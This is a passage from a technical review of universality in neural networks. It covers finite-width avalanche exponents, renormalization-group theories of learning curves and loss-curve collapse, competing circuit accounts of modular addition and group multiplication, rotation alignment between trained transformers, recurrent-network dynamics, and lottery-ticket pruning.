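All of this assumes infinitely wide layers. In a real network the Gaussian description is approximate, and its error shrinks as the layers get wider. According to *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, neurons in the first layer of a random network are independent, those in the second interact weakly, and the interactions grow in deeper layers.

Ghavasieh (2025), in *Tuning Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, keeps the recursion for the variance but adds the noise that comes from finite width. The derivation has three steps:

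1. In a layer of N neurons, the average squared output is an average over N random values. By the central limit theorem, it misses g(K) by a random amount whose typical size is proportional to 1/√N.
2. Near the critical point the signals are small, so only the behaviour of the activation function φ near zero matters. Write its square as φ²(x) = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + c₃x³ + c₄x⁴.
3. Put this expansion into both the recursion and the noise. With η a fresh Gaussian random number of variance 1 in each layer, the result is

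change in K per layer = h + rK − aK² + √(2D₁K + 2D₂K²) · η

The term with a = −3C_W·c₄ limits the growth of the signal when a is positive. The other four couplings determine the behaviour near zero:

- r = C_W·c₂ − 1 is the net growth per layer, or the net damping if it is negative.
- h = C_W·c₀ + C_b is a constant input that stops the signal from dying out.
- D₁ = C_W²c₁²/(2N) is the strength of noise whose variance is proportional to K.
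- D₂ = C_W²(3c₁c₃ + c₂²)/N is the strength of noise whose variance is proportional to K².

If h is zero, a layer with no signal passes none on, and every later layer is silent too. Ghavasieh studies the excursions away from this silent state and calls them avalanches, a word borrowed from neuroscience, where it means bursts of activity among neurons. An avalanche is a run of consecutive layers in which K stays above a small threshold. Its duration T is the number of layers in the run, and its size S is the sum of K over them. At criticality, the probability of a duration T falls as T^(−τ_d), the probability of a size S falls as S^(−τ_s), and the average size for a given duration grows as T^γ. (Ghavasieh's text prints this last exponent as γ − 1, but the values below require γ.)

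When D₁ dominates, changing variables to x = 2√K turns the equation into one for a random walk whose steps have a constant typical size. As long as h is less than D₁/2, the walker is also pulled towards zero, more strongly as it gets closer. Earlier work on such walks gives exponents (τ_s, τ_d, γ) of (3/2, 2, 2), which Ghavasieh identifies with directed percolation, a standard model of activity that spreads and can die out permanently.

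When D₁ and h are both zero, x = log K is an ordinary random walk, with no drift if r = D₂. The chance that a driftless walk first returns to its starting point after T steps falls as T^(−3/2). Its typical height grows as √T, so the area under it grows as T^(3/2). That gives τ_d = 3/2 and γ = 3/2, and Ghavasieh's value for τ_s is 4/3.

The three exponents are related. The chance of an avalanche longer than T falls as T^(−(τ_d−1)), and the chance of one larger than S falls as S^(−(τ_s−1)). If an avalanche of duration T has a size of about T^γ, then the avalanches longer than T are roughly those larger than T^γ, so the two chances must fall at the same rate as T grows. This gives γ = (τ_d − 1)/(τ_s − 1). The table shows this check for both classes and for earlier simulations of random tanh networks.

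| Case | τ_s | τ_d | γ | (τ_d − 1)/(τ_s − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed-percolation class | 3/2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Random-walk class | 4/3 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| Earlier tanh simulations | 1.33 | 1.53 | 1.58 | 1.61 |

The relation holds exactly for the two classes. For tanh the two values differ by about 0.03, which rounding alone could explain. But satisfying the relation doesn't show that a network belongs to either class, because any process with power laws of this kind would satisfy it. The exponents themselves are better evidence of the class, and those for tanh are much closer to the random walk's. This agrees with the theory, which gives tanh a D₁ of zero, although the simulations came before the theory and so didn't test a prediction.

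Ghavasieh tested the predictions by simulating the noisy variance recursion with N = 1,000, without a trained network, weight matrices or data. Each step drew 1,000 Gaussian numbers, passed them through the activation function and used the average of the squared outputs to compute the next variance. The simulation ran for 200 million steps for each of two artificial activation functions, and the exponents matched the predictions. This is good evidence that the mathematics leading from the recursion to the random processes is sound. It is weaker evidence about real networks, because each step represents a layer and no real network has close to 200 million layers.

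The directed-percolation class also probably includes few of the activation functions used in practice. The coefficient c₁ equals 2φ(0)φ′(0), where φ′(0) is the slope at zero, so it is zero for any smooth function that passes through the origin. Tanh, sine, Swish and GELU all pass through the origin, so D₁ is zero for all of them. Ghavasieh represented the class with an artificial function, choosing c₀ = 10⁻²⁰ and c₁ = 10⁻³. An activation function with these values would have a slope of about five million at zero.

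Tanh and Swish therefore have the same type of noise near silence, although Roberts, Yaida and Hanin's scheme puts them in different classes. The two classifications are compatible because their scheme concerns the average variance, while the noise type concerns fluctuations in that variance. A network's universality class is therefore defined only with respect to a specified quantity.

### The renormalization group applied to learning curves

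Training correlates the weights with each other and with the data, so trained networks are harder to analyse. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, start from the case where this is still manageable, a very wide network trained by gradient descent with added noise. The outputs of such a network follow a Gaussian distribution, and the function it is learning splits into separate patterns, or modes, which the network learns independently. Each mode has a strength λ, which depends on the data and the architecture and determines how easily the network learns it. After training on P examples, the network has learned a fraction

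λ / (λ + κ/P)

of the mode, where κ measures how strongly the training procedure restrains the network from fitting its data. A mode with λ far above κ/P is almost completely learned, and one with λ far below κ/P is hardly learned at all. More data lowers the threshold.

For many real datasets, the strength of the k-th mode falls roughly as k^(−(1+α)). Peraza Coppola and colleagues assume this scaling and also assume that the squared contribution of the k-th mode to the target function falls as k^(−(1+β)). These power laws give them a notion of scale. Their coarse-graining step averages over the modes that are hardest to learn, and their rescaling step stretches the remaining range of k back to its original length. Earlier RG treatments of trained networks left out the rescaling, which is needed to determine properly whether a perturbation grows or shrinks.

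The perturbation is an interaction between modes, with strength U. It can come from the network's finite width or from a change in the loss function. U grows under repeated coarse-graining, so it is relevant in the renormalisation-group sense. But the coarse-graining only has to continue until it reaches the modes that the network can learn. With more data it reaches them sooner, so U grows less. Networks with different values of U therefore approach the same Gaussian learning curve as the amount of data, P, increases. Howard, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points*, similarly propose that the infinitely wide network is a fixed point and finite width is a perturbation of it.

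The systematic part of the error falls as P^(−β/(1+α)), and the part due to random variation between trained networks falls as P^(−α/(1+α)). In the main numerical example, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, doubling the data reduces the systematic part by about 16% and the random part by about 11%.

The approach to the common curve can be extremely slow. In the same example, the largest correction due to U shrinks relative to the main term as P^(−1/6), so reducing its relative size tenfold takes a million times as much data. Peraza Coppola and colleagues warn that the corrections may be significant at any realistic amount of data.

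Their theory differs from the ordinary RG in several ways. The modes are discrete, and the interaction links them across the whole range of k, unlike the forces between neighbours in a magnet. As a result, U has no single growth exponent. Its effects scale with exponents anywhere between 2β − 1 and 2β, which the paper calls a scaling interval. The flow equations also depend explicitly on how much coarse-graining has been done, so there is no counterpart of the Wilson–Fisher fixed point, which gives three-dimensional fluids and magnets their common exponents. The remaining universality comes from a fixed point without interactions, so it resembles the example of summed random numbers more than a magnet at its critical temperature.

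Peraza Coppola and colleagues tested whether the theory could make a system trained on 500 examples match one trained on 1,000. They simulated both with the same settings, and the smaller system made larger errors. They then gave it new values of κ and U, calculated from the flow equations, and its errors (divided by the square root of the number of examples) matched those of the larger system for the modes the two shared. Most analogies between networks and the RG don't lead to a quantitative prediction like this. However, the simulation used strong regularisation (a large κ), where the approximations hold, and those approximations make training error and test error identical. The authors left the comparison with real-world networks to later work.

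### Loss curves that collapse

In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) provide evidence from networks trained in a more usual way. They trained transformers with roughly 10 to 80 million parameters to predict chess moves or the next piece of a small image, and tracked the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. They trained each model for the time that makes the best use of computing power at its size. From every loss curve they subtracted an estimate of the lowest achievable loss, L₀, then divided the result by its value at the end of training. Plotted against the fraction of training completed, the curves for all sizes were nearly identical.

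The agreement was closest when the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, fell to zero during training. The differences between the normalised curves of different models were then smaller, for up to the last half of training, than the differences between runs of one model with different random seeds. Qiu and colleagues call this supercollapse. It is possible because dividing a run's loss by its own final loss cancels much of that run's random variation.

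A short calculation explains the basic collapse. With a constant learning rate, the loss of a model with m parameters after t training tokens is approximately

loss = L₀ + t^(−μ) + m^(−ν)

in suitable units. Computing cost is proportional to t × m. Minimising the loss at a fixed cost gives μt^(−μ) = νm^(−ν), so at the end of training t^(−μ) equals ρm^(−ν), where ρ = ν/μ. At a fraction x of the way through, the loss above L₀ is ρx^(−μ)m^(−ν) + m^(−ν). Dividing by its final value gives

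(ρx^(−μ) + 1) / (ρ + 1)

and the model's size has cancelled out. For other learning-rate schedules, Qiu and colleagues use a model of the noise in training to argue that a schedule distorts the curves of all sizes in nearly the same way.

The collapse is easy to break. When Qiu and colleagues increased training length too quickly with model size, the curves for larger chess models moved downwards. They also trained fully connected networks with the same learning rate at every width, and the curves separated even at small sizes where the final losses were almost the same.

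In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the result to language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. Their curves collapsed if models of every size had the same number of training tokens per parameter, the same learning-rate schedule, and the same fraction of training over which the optimiser in effect averages its updates. The published curves of Meta's Llama 2 models, which differ in tokens per parameter and in the averaging fraction, do not collapse. Bergsma and colleagues also used the collapse to detect a numerical fault in one of their own training runs well before the raw loss began to rise.

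The calculation above works only if L₀ is subtracted, and Qiu and colleagues got their best collapse that way. But Bergsma and colleagues got theirs by dividing by the final loss without subtracting anything, so the sum of two power laws may not be the whole reason the larger models' curves collapse.

Physicists draw similar plots for samples of one material that differ only in size. Universality is the stronger claim that different materials share a curve, and neither set of experiments establishes it. The models within each collapse share their data and most of their design, and each learning-rate schedule gives a different curve. Qiu and colleagues took the power laws as given and did not derive the collapse from the RG, though they suggested that a theory like the RG might one day explain the power laws.

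### Aggregate classes and particular circuits

A random tanh network's universality class is fixed before training and does not depend on the task the network later learns. We therefore cannot use the class to predict which circuits the network will form or whether the circuits for two tasks will overlap. In the theory of learning curves, the class does depend on the task, but only through α and β, which describe how quickly the strengths of the modes fall off. Two tasks with the same α and β would have the same exponents in this theory even if they had no patterns in common.

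Conversely, two language models might both form induction heads but follow different loss curves because their learning-rate schedules differed. A layer's variance combines contributions from every neuron, and the average loss combines contributions from every prediction. The classes in this theory depend on the activation function, the initialisation, the data spectrum and the training recipe.

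## Controlled experiments on small networks whose task is fully understood

Some tasks are so simple that researchers can write down the whole algorithm a network has learned and compare it across training runs. The most popular is modular addition, which works like addition on a clock face. On a clock with 7 hours, for example, 3 + 5 makes 1. The networks are small enough that researchers can train thousands of them, varying the random seed, architecture or training settings. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether these networks share an algorithm, although a universality class of circuits should be easier to find here than anywhere else.

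### Modular addition with cosines

The network receives two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and has to choose the right answer c from the same range. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 how a small transformer did this for p = 113. It gave every possible answer a score of roughly this form:

score of c = sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) over a few frequencies k

If c is right, a + b − c is either 0 or p, and every cosine equals 1. For p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the right answer is 1 and the scores are:

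| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 1 and 2 together | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer beats its closest rivals, 0 and 2, by only 0.38. Those two do badly at k = 2, so adding that frequency widens the margin to 1.60, and using all three widens it to 3.50. (Frequencies 4, 5 and 6 just repeat the columns for 3, 2 and 1.)

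To compute these scores, the network stores each number a as a point on a circle, at the angle 2πka/p, with a separate circle for each frequency k. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies that found such circles and calls them a robust regularity. The network then has to add the angles of a and b. Because cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y, this means multiplying two learned numbers, which layers built from weighted sums and ReLUs cannot do directly. Most of the disagreement is about how networks work around this limitation. Comparing the summed angle with each possible c takes only another weighted sum.

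### From addition to other groups

Modular addition is one example of what mathematicians call a group, a set whose elements can be combined in pairs and where every combination can be undone. Another is S₅, the 120 ways of reordering five objects, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. Chughtai and colleagues, whose experiments supported only the weak form of the universality hypothesis, proposed a single method for all groups. It relies on representations, which assign a matrix to every element so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. The method has three steps:

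1. Look up the matrices for a and b.
2. Multiply them to get the matrix of the combined element.
3. For each possible answer c, multiply this matrix by the inverse of c's matrix and add up the diagonal entries of the result. The total is highest when c is right, because the product is then the identity matrix.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations by the angle 2πka/p, and step 3 gives twice the cosine in the formula above. The group S₅ has six basic representations besides the trivial one. The simplest, called sign, is +1 if the reordering takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Another, called standard, uses 4 × 4 matrices. A network can use any selection of representations, just as it can use any selection of frequencies for modular addition.

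In the network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely, the sign and standard representations together explained about 85% of the variation in the scores for all 120 answers. Keeping only that part of the scores cut the test loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. Removing the combined matrix for the standard representation from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

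They found the same method in fully connected networks and transformers trained on seven groups, with four random seeds for each combination. However, the representations the networks learned varied from seed to seed. The 50 networks trained on S₅ usually learned the sign and standard representations, but some learned other or additional ones, and none learned the largest. The researchers had guessed that networks would prefer simpler representations, but found only a loose tendency to do so. Transformers learned fewer representations than fully connected networks, despite having more parameters.

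Step 2 is the weak point of the account. For the neurons devoted to the standard representation, only 11% of the variation in activity matched the combined matrix. About 77% matched the separate matrices for a and b, which the network did not need for its answer. Chughtai and colleagues worked out how ReLUs can multiply representations that are single numbers, such as sign, but not how they can multiply larger matrices, so a different explanation of the same neurons was still possible.

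### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) raised the next challenge using modular addition itself. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, they trained two versions of a transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which can multiply. The other had attention fixed to weight both inputs equally, so it could only add them. Both learned the task perfectly and placed the numbers on circles, but the researchers concluded that the two versions combined the numbers differently.

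They call the method with ordinary attention the Clock, since it adds the two angles as one would on a clock. The other method, the Pizza, starts from the midpoint between the two points on the circle. If x and y are the angles of a and b, the midpoint is

cos((x − y)/2) × (cos((x + y)/2), sin((x + y)/2))

The part in the second bracket points in a direction that depends only on the sum. It uses half the required angle, and the factor in front may be negative, which flips the direction. Absolute values take care of both problems, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t, and a pair of ReLUs can compute an absolute value. The final score is close to

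|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between a and b. In the example with p = 7, a = 3, b = 5 and k = 1, the factor is 0.62. The right answer therefore scores 0.62, and its nearest rivals score 0.39. If the inputs are 3 apart, the factor falls to 0.22, because the two points are then nearly opposite each other on the circle and their midpoint is close to the centre.

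Zhong and colleagues used this blind spot to tell the methods apart. When they kept only one circle of the constant-attention network, its overall accuracy fell to 33%, with zero accuracy at particular differences between a and b. Keeping three circles raised accuracy to 91%, because different frequencies have blind spots in different places. The network with ordinary attention was right every time with three circles. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from each isolated circle of the constant-attention network, while the Clock formula explained about 75%.

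Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention somewhere between constant and ordinary. They found a fairly sharp boundary between Pizza and Clock, and wider networks needed more attention before switching from Pizza to Clock. They call this an algorithmic phase transition. As in a physical phase transition, a small change in a control parameter produces a different kind of state, but they measured no exponent at the boundary. Some networks near the boundary may also use one method on some circles and the other on the rest.

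Only about a third of the one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12% of the deeper ones, passed the strict test for circular embeddings and entered the main comparison. The others showed lines or twisted curves, which Zhong and colleagues interpreted as further algorithms. A later, simpler explanation is that plotting two main directions of the embeddings that belong to different frequencies produces such a curve even when the network stores ordinary circles.

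### Coset circuits

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), Stander, Yu and colleagues gave a rival account for S₅ and the larger group S₆. They reverse-engineered one-hidden-layer networks trained on the same task as Chughtai's and found that the neurons sorted reorderings into cosets. A coset is a shifted copy of a subgroup, which is a smaller group inside the larger one. The 24 reorderings in S₅ that leave position 1 alone form a subgroup, and the 24 that move the object in position 1 to position 5 are one of its cosets.

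Cosets allow a network to combine reorderings without multiplying matrices. Suppose b moves the object in position 1 to position 3, and a moves the object in position 3 to position 5. Doing b and then a moves the object from position 1 to position 5. To compute this, the network only needs to represent which of five cosets b belongs to and which of five a belongs to. A few more facts of this kind identify the right answer among the 120 possible reorderings.

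*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes the coset result as a refutation of the claim that networks everywhere use the representation method. But the two accounts can give the same scores up to a constant. Suppose a network scores each answer by the number of positions at which it matches the true result. The right answer gets 5, and an answer that differs by one swap gets 3. Under the standard representation, the same two answers get 4 and 2, and every score is one less than the number of matches. Subtracting 1 from every score does not change which answer wins. The accounts differ only in their claims about the neurons, so no analysis of the scores alone could distinguish them.

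Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to reconcile the two earlier explanations in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. They found additional structure in the same kind of network and described it in terms drawn from both. As an unusually strict check, they turned this description into a mathematical proof of a lower limit on the network's accuracy. The proof had to take less computation than trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs. A vague or mistaken explanation gives a limit too low to be useful. For 45% of their networks trained on S₅, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, while the earlier explanations by themselves gave no useful guarantee.

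That is good evidence for the combined explanation in those networks. The result is harder to interpret for the other 55%, because a weak guarantee may mean either that the network works differently or that the proof's approximations were too loose.

### One abstract algorithm for modular addition

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock, the Pizza and coset circuits are versions of one abstract algorithm. They base this argument on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets a calculation with a large modulus be split into several with smaller ones. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, and only one number is in both cosets.

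A prime modulus such as 7 or 59 can't be split this way. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduce approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers to which a neuron of a given frequency responds similarly. In the table for p = 7, the answers with positive scores are 0, 1 and 2 at k = 1, but 1, 4 and 5 at k = 2. Each set is an approximate coset, and only the right answer, 1, belongs to both. The proposed algorithm picks a few frequencies, finds the approximate coset that contains the answer at each one, and chooses the number they share.

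The main evidence comes from individual neurons. Before the ReLU, most first-layer neurons followed the formula of a cosine wave in a plus a cosine wave in b of the same frequency. McCracken and colleagues replaced the neurons in fully connected networks of one to four layers with fitted waves, and the networks kept their perfect accuracy over much of a large grid of training settings, with ten random seeds at each point. Transformers fitted the formula in the first layer too, but many neurons in their later layers also needed a wave in a + b.

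They also counted frequencies. In fully connected networks and in both kinds of transformer, the number of frequencies grew roughly as the logarithm of the modulus, for moduli into the thousands. A calculation with randomly chosen frequencies suggests why a few are enough. It requires the right answer to beat every rival by a fraction δ of the highest possible score, with probability ρ. For a modulus n, the number of frequencies m then has to satisfy

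m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With δ ≈ 0.156 and ρ = 0.5, this reduces to m > ln n, which is about 4.1 for n = 59 and 8.5 for n = 4,999. The paper presents the formula as a theorem, but it is better treated as an estimate, because the proof replaces each cosine with a parabola and so overstates the margin. McCracken and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows which δ and ρ describe a real network. The calculation therefore supports logarithmic growth more than any particular value of m.

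This logarithmic growth is the closest thing in the dispute to the shared quantity that a universality class requires. By contrast, a fully connected network with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding uses every available frequency (29 for n = 59), so the number of frequencies grows in proportion to the modulus. Adding either a second hidden layer or a learned embedding makes the growth logarithmic. Depth and embeddings therefore seem to determine which class a network belongs to, but McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why the change happens, and they offer no coarse-graining step to explain it.

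The approximate cosets are weaker evidence. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that any neuron that follows a wave satisfies the theorem about approximate cosets, so finding them adds little once we know that the neurons follow waves. The researchers first expected to find exact cosets, and widened the definition after they saw networks using frequencies that don't divide the modulus. The revision was reasonable, but the networks that prompted it can't also be used to test it. Their conjecture that approximate cosets will appear in networks trained on other groups is a better test because it could turn out to be false.

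### The same two networks, compared at different levels

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and argued that the Clock does not occur naturally at all. They treated all the neurons that share a frequency as one object and studied the shape formed by their joint activity before the ReLU, over all pairs of inputs. The shape depends on the phases of the neurons, that is, on how far each neuron's two waves are shifted. There are two main cases:

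- If each neuron shifts its wave in a and its wave in b by the same amount, the group's activity depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle. The result is a flat disc, as the Pizza requires.
- If the two shifts are independent, the group keeps the two points separate. The result is a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which takes four dimensions to hold in this form.

The Clock algorithm would require a circle, which neither case allows. Across hundreds of trained networks, transformers formed discs whether their attention was constant or ordinary. Networks without attention that received the two embeddings side by side formed tori.

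Among the networks they analysed were the two trained transformers that Zhong and colleagues had used as their typical Pizza and typical Clock. So the two groups of researchers reached different conclusions about identical weights, and their measurements are compatible:

| What the researchers compared | Typical Pizza | Typical Clock | Alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Circles | Circles | Yes |
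| Joint activity of first-layer neurons with one frequency | Disc | Disc | Yes, nearly |
| Similarity of the scores' response to small changes in the two embeddings | 99% | 33% | No |
| Share of the variation in right-answer scores that the difference a − b leaves unexplained | 0.17 | 0.85 | No |
| Overall calculation | From two points on a circle to the point for their sum | The same | Yes, but so is every correct network with circles |

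The same pattern holds across many networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured the distance between architectures with a statistic that is zero for identical distributions. When they compared the inputs to which neurons responded most strongly, the two kinds of transformer were 0.034 apart, about a fifth of the distance from either to the networks that form tori. On Zhong and colleagues' measure, in the table's third row, the transformers were 0.775 apart, around 60% of the distance to those networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still call the transformers very close under every metric, which is too strong a description of the second result.

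They attribute the remaining differences mainly to how well a network's frequencies complement each other and how unequal the phases of its neurons are. They also note that, with ordinary attention, a few first-layer neurons carry a wave in a + b, so attention contributes a little of the multiplication the Clock needs. The typical Clock network is probably best described as mostly a Pizza in its first layer but more like a Clock by the time it produces scores.

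Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still claim universality for the networks with tori also, arguing that a disc is a flattened torus and that all the networks turn a torus into a circle. But two inputs that each lie on a circle always form a torus together, and the answers to modular addition always form a circle. Any network that starts from circles and answers correctly must therefore turn a torus into a circle, so the networks agree at that level because they all solve the task.

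More generally, researchers can usually find a level at which two successful networks agree and another at which they differ. Universality is therefore easy to claim if they choose the level after looking at the networks, much as an arbitrarily flexible alignment can match any network to any algorithm. To make the claim informative, they would have to fix the level beforehand and include some networks that solve the task but fail the comparison. The frequency counts come closest to doing this.

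### Matching networks by a rotation

We can avoid choosing a level afterwards by specifying exactly which differences shouldn't count. In a transformer, every layer reads from and writes to a shared vector called the residual stream. If we rotate this vector and adjust all the weights to compensate, the model's outputs stay the same, provided the normalisation steps allow it. Two models that differ only by such a rotation are therefore the same model in different coordinates.

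*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested whether separately trained transformers of the same design are related in this way. McCann used a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters that checks sequences of brackets, and nine Pythia language models with about 70 million parameters each, trained from different random seeds.

McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one model and applied it to another. At most places inside the models, it reconstructed the activity less accurately than simply predicting the average would. McCann then used one batch of text to find the rotation that best aligned the two models' activity. After the rotation, the autoencoder explained 98 to 99% of the variation in the bracket models and 85 to 99% in Pythia. The rotations looked like random draws from all possible rotations, as one might expect if nothing in training favours particular coordinates.

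These reconstruction figures are weaker evidence than they seem. In the bracket models, the same autoencoders explained 94 to 98% of the variation in random noise matched to the averages and correlations of real activity. A rotation could therefore do well just by aligning the correlations, even if the models share no features. A stricter test checks whether a given feature responds to the same inputs in both models. In Pythia, rotation raised the average correlation on this test from nearly zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, which suggests real but partial agreement.

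Other results are harder to reconcile with a simple rotation. Dictionaries trained separately on two Pythia models had closely matching feature directions, with an average cosine above 0.9 at intermediate layers. If one model's coordinates were a random rotation of the other's, most of these directions should be almost perpendicular in 512 dimensions. McCann's explanation is that the autoencoder's encoder is rotated while its decoder is not. But both work in the same space, so it is difficult to see how this resolves the conflict.

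McCann also found clear differences at the level of circuits. In the bracket models, the best alignment still left the weights hundreds of times further apart than the limit set before the analysis. The effect of removing each component in one model predicted the effect in another only moderately, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.69. These models shared fixed input and output weights, which should have made them easier to match. Rotation accounted for much of the difference in activity but left considerable differences in how the components performed the task. The result comes from a single author, who leaves models with more than 10 billion parameters to future work.

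### Recurrent networks

The same question came up earlier in research on recurrent networks, which feed their activity back in at every time step and so can retain information. Neuroscientists often use them as models of brain circuits. To see how such a network works, researchers look for its dynamical fixed points, which are patterns of activity that the network's update leaves unchanged. Nearby activity settles into a stable fixed point but moves away from an unstable one in at least one direction.

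Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained thousands of recurrent networks of four designs on three tasks for *Universality and Individuality in Neural Dynamics Across Large Populations of Recurrent Networks* (2019). In one task, the networks had to remember three separate bits, each of which could be switched to +1 or −1 by an occasional pulse. The networks developed eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of bits, arranged like the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points between them governed the switches from one memory to another.

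Standard similarity measures often showed considerable differences in the geometry of activity between networks of different designs. But the arrangement of fixed points, including which ones led to which, was much the same in all of them. Some of this agreement was inevitable, because a network that has to hold any of eight memories indefinitely needs at least eight separate stable states. The shared pattern of transitions is more informative, since the task doesn't determine it so directly.

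The main evidence across tasks comes from *Flexible Multitask Computation in Recurrent Networks Utilizes Shared Dynamical Motifs*, by Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024). They trained single networks on 15 tasks from neuroscience, such as remembering the direction of a stimulus and responding towards it or away from it after a delay. The networks reused dynamical motifs, which are patterns of activity over time that carry out a particular computation. For example, several tasks that involved remembering a direction used the same ring of stable states, with one place on the ring for each direction.

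Driscoll and colleagues supported this with interventions. In networks whose units could only have positive activity, clusters of units carried particular motifs, and disabling a cluster mainly harmed the tasks that relied on its motif. Networks that had learned some tasks could also learn a new one quickly by recombining existing motifs. This is stronger evidence than an overlap in components, because it concerns what the shared parts do. However, the reuse is within one set of weights, and training a network on all the tasks together obviously favours reuse.

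Dynamical fixed points and the fixed points of the renormalization group (RG) share a name and some mathematics but are largely unrelated. A dynamical fixed point is a pattern of activity that a recurrent network leaves unchanged from one time step to the next, whereas an RG fixed point is a description of a whole system that stays the same after coarse-graining and rescaling. In both cases researchers study small departures from the fixed point and ask which ones grow, but running a network for longer doesn't describe it more coarsely. Even if two networks have the same eight stable states, their dynamical fixed points alone don't show whether they share a universality class.

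Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks to measure how much their solutions differed in behaviour, dynamics and weights. More complex tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike but their weights less alike, so whether harder tasks seem to produce more varied solutions depends on which of the two is compared. Larger networks were more alike in all three respects.

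## Pruning experiments: sparse subnetworks moved between tasks

Engineers can delete most of the weights in a trained network with little loss of accuracy. In 2019, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that a large network with random starting weights contains a small subnetwork that could learn the task just as well by itself. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket. Other researchers then found that a winning ticket from one task often works on another, and Redman and colleagues used the renormalization group (RG) to explain why. Their work is the most direct attempt to connect transfer between tasks with universality classes.

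### Finding a ticket and moving it

The usual way to find a winning ticket is iterative magnitude pruning (IMP):

1. Train the network.
2. Delete the smallest remaining weights, for example 20% of them.
3. Reset the surviving weights to their values at the start of training or shortly afterwards.
4. Repeat until the network is as sparse as desired.

Ten rounds of pruning, each removing 20% of the remaining weights, leave about 11% of the original weights. The record of which weights survive is called a mask, and a ticket is a mask together with the starting weights. A winning ticket is at least as accurate as the full network after the same amount of training. The starting weights matter because the same mask usually trains less well from a fresh random start. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) points out that the search takes a lot of computation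 because every round includes another training run.

In 2019, Ari Morcos and colleagues moved sparse subnetworks, or tickets, between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs sorted into 10 and 100 categories. Later studies moved them between language tasks and between networks of different depths. *BnBERT-iPET* (2026), a study of a Bengali language model, defines a universal subnetwork as one that matches the full model on every task in a given set, with a suitable output layer for each task. This definition concerns only performance, so subnetworks could meet it for different reasons.

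Testing which of ten tasks can exchange tickets would take 90 transfers, one in each direction for every pair. Redman and colleagues hoped to replace these with one set of measurements per task. If the measurements for two tasks agreed, their tickets should be interchangeable.

### Pruning as a renormalization step

Redman and colleagues match the activity of a network's neurons to the arrows in the model magnet, the weights to the forces between arrows, and the loss to the energy. Each round of IMP then counts as one RG step in the space of weights.

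Their explanation of transfer starts from earlier evidence that training soon confines a network to a few directions in that space. Weights that have no effect along these directions are irrelevant, and IMP should remove them. Deleting the other weights, which are relevant, changes the solution that training reaches. They therefore expect tickets to transfer between models with the same relevant directions.

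Pruning has some parallels with the physics of magnets. A pruned network's error follows a power law over a range of densities (fractions of weights remaining), as magnetisation does near the critical temperature. Many small rounds of pruning also find better tickets than one large round, just as numerical RG calculations for magnets work best in many small steps.

### From shares to exponents

A network has too many weights to follow one by one, so Redman and colleagues group them by layer or by block of layers. They add up the absolute values of the surviving weights in block i after n rounds and divide by the same sum for the whole network. The result, M_i(n), is the block's share of the total. Its growth factor in one round is

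λ_i = M_i(n+1) / M_i(n)

and they average this over all rounds. Because λ_i depends on how much each round removes, they convert it to an exponent σ_i:

σ_i = ln λ_i / ln c, where c = 1/(1 − x)

and x is the fraction of the remaining weights that the round removes. Suppose a block's share rises from 0.250 to 0.260 while IMP removes 20% of the weights. Then λ = 1.04, c = 1.25 and σ = ln 1.04 / ln 1.25, or about 0.18. A positive σ makes the block relevant and a negative σ makes it irrelevant.

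The paper's main text describes c as a number between 0 and 1. The logarithm of such a number is negative, so this definition would reverse every sign. Appendix B instead gives c = 1.25 for 20% pruning, which fits the reported results.

### The measured exponents

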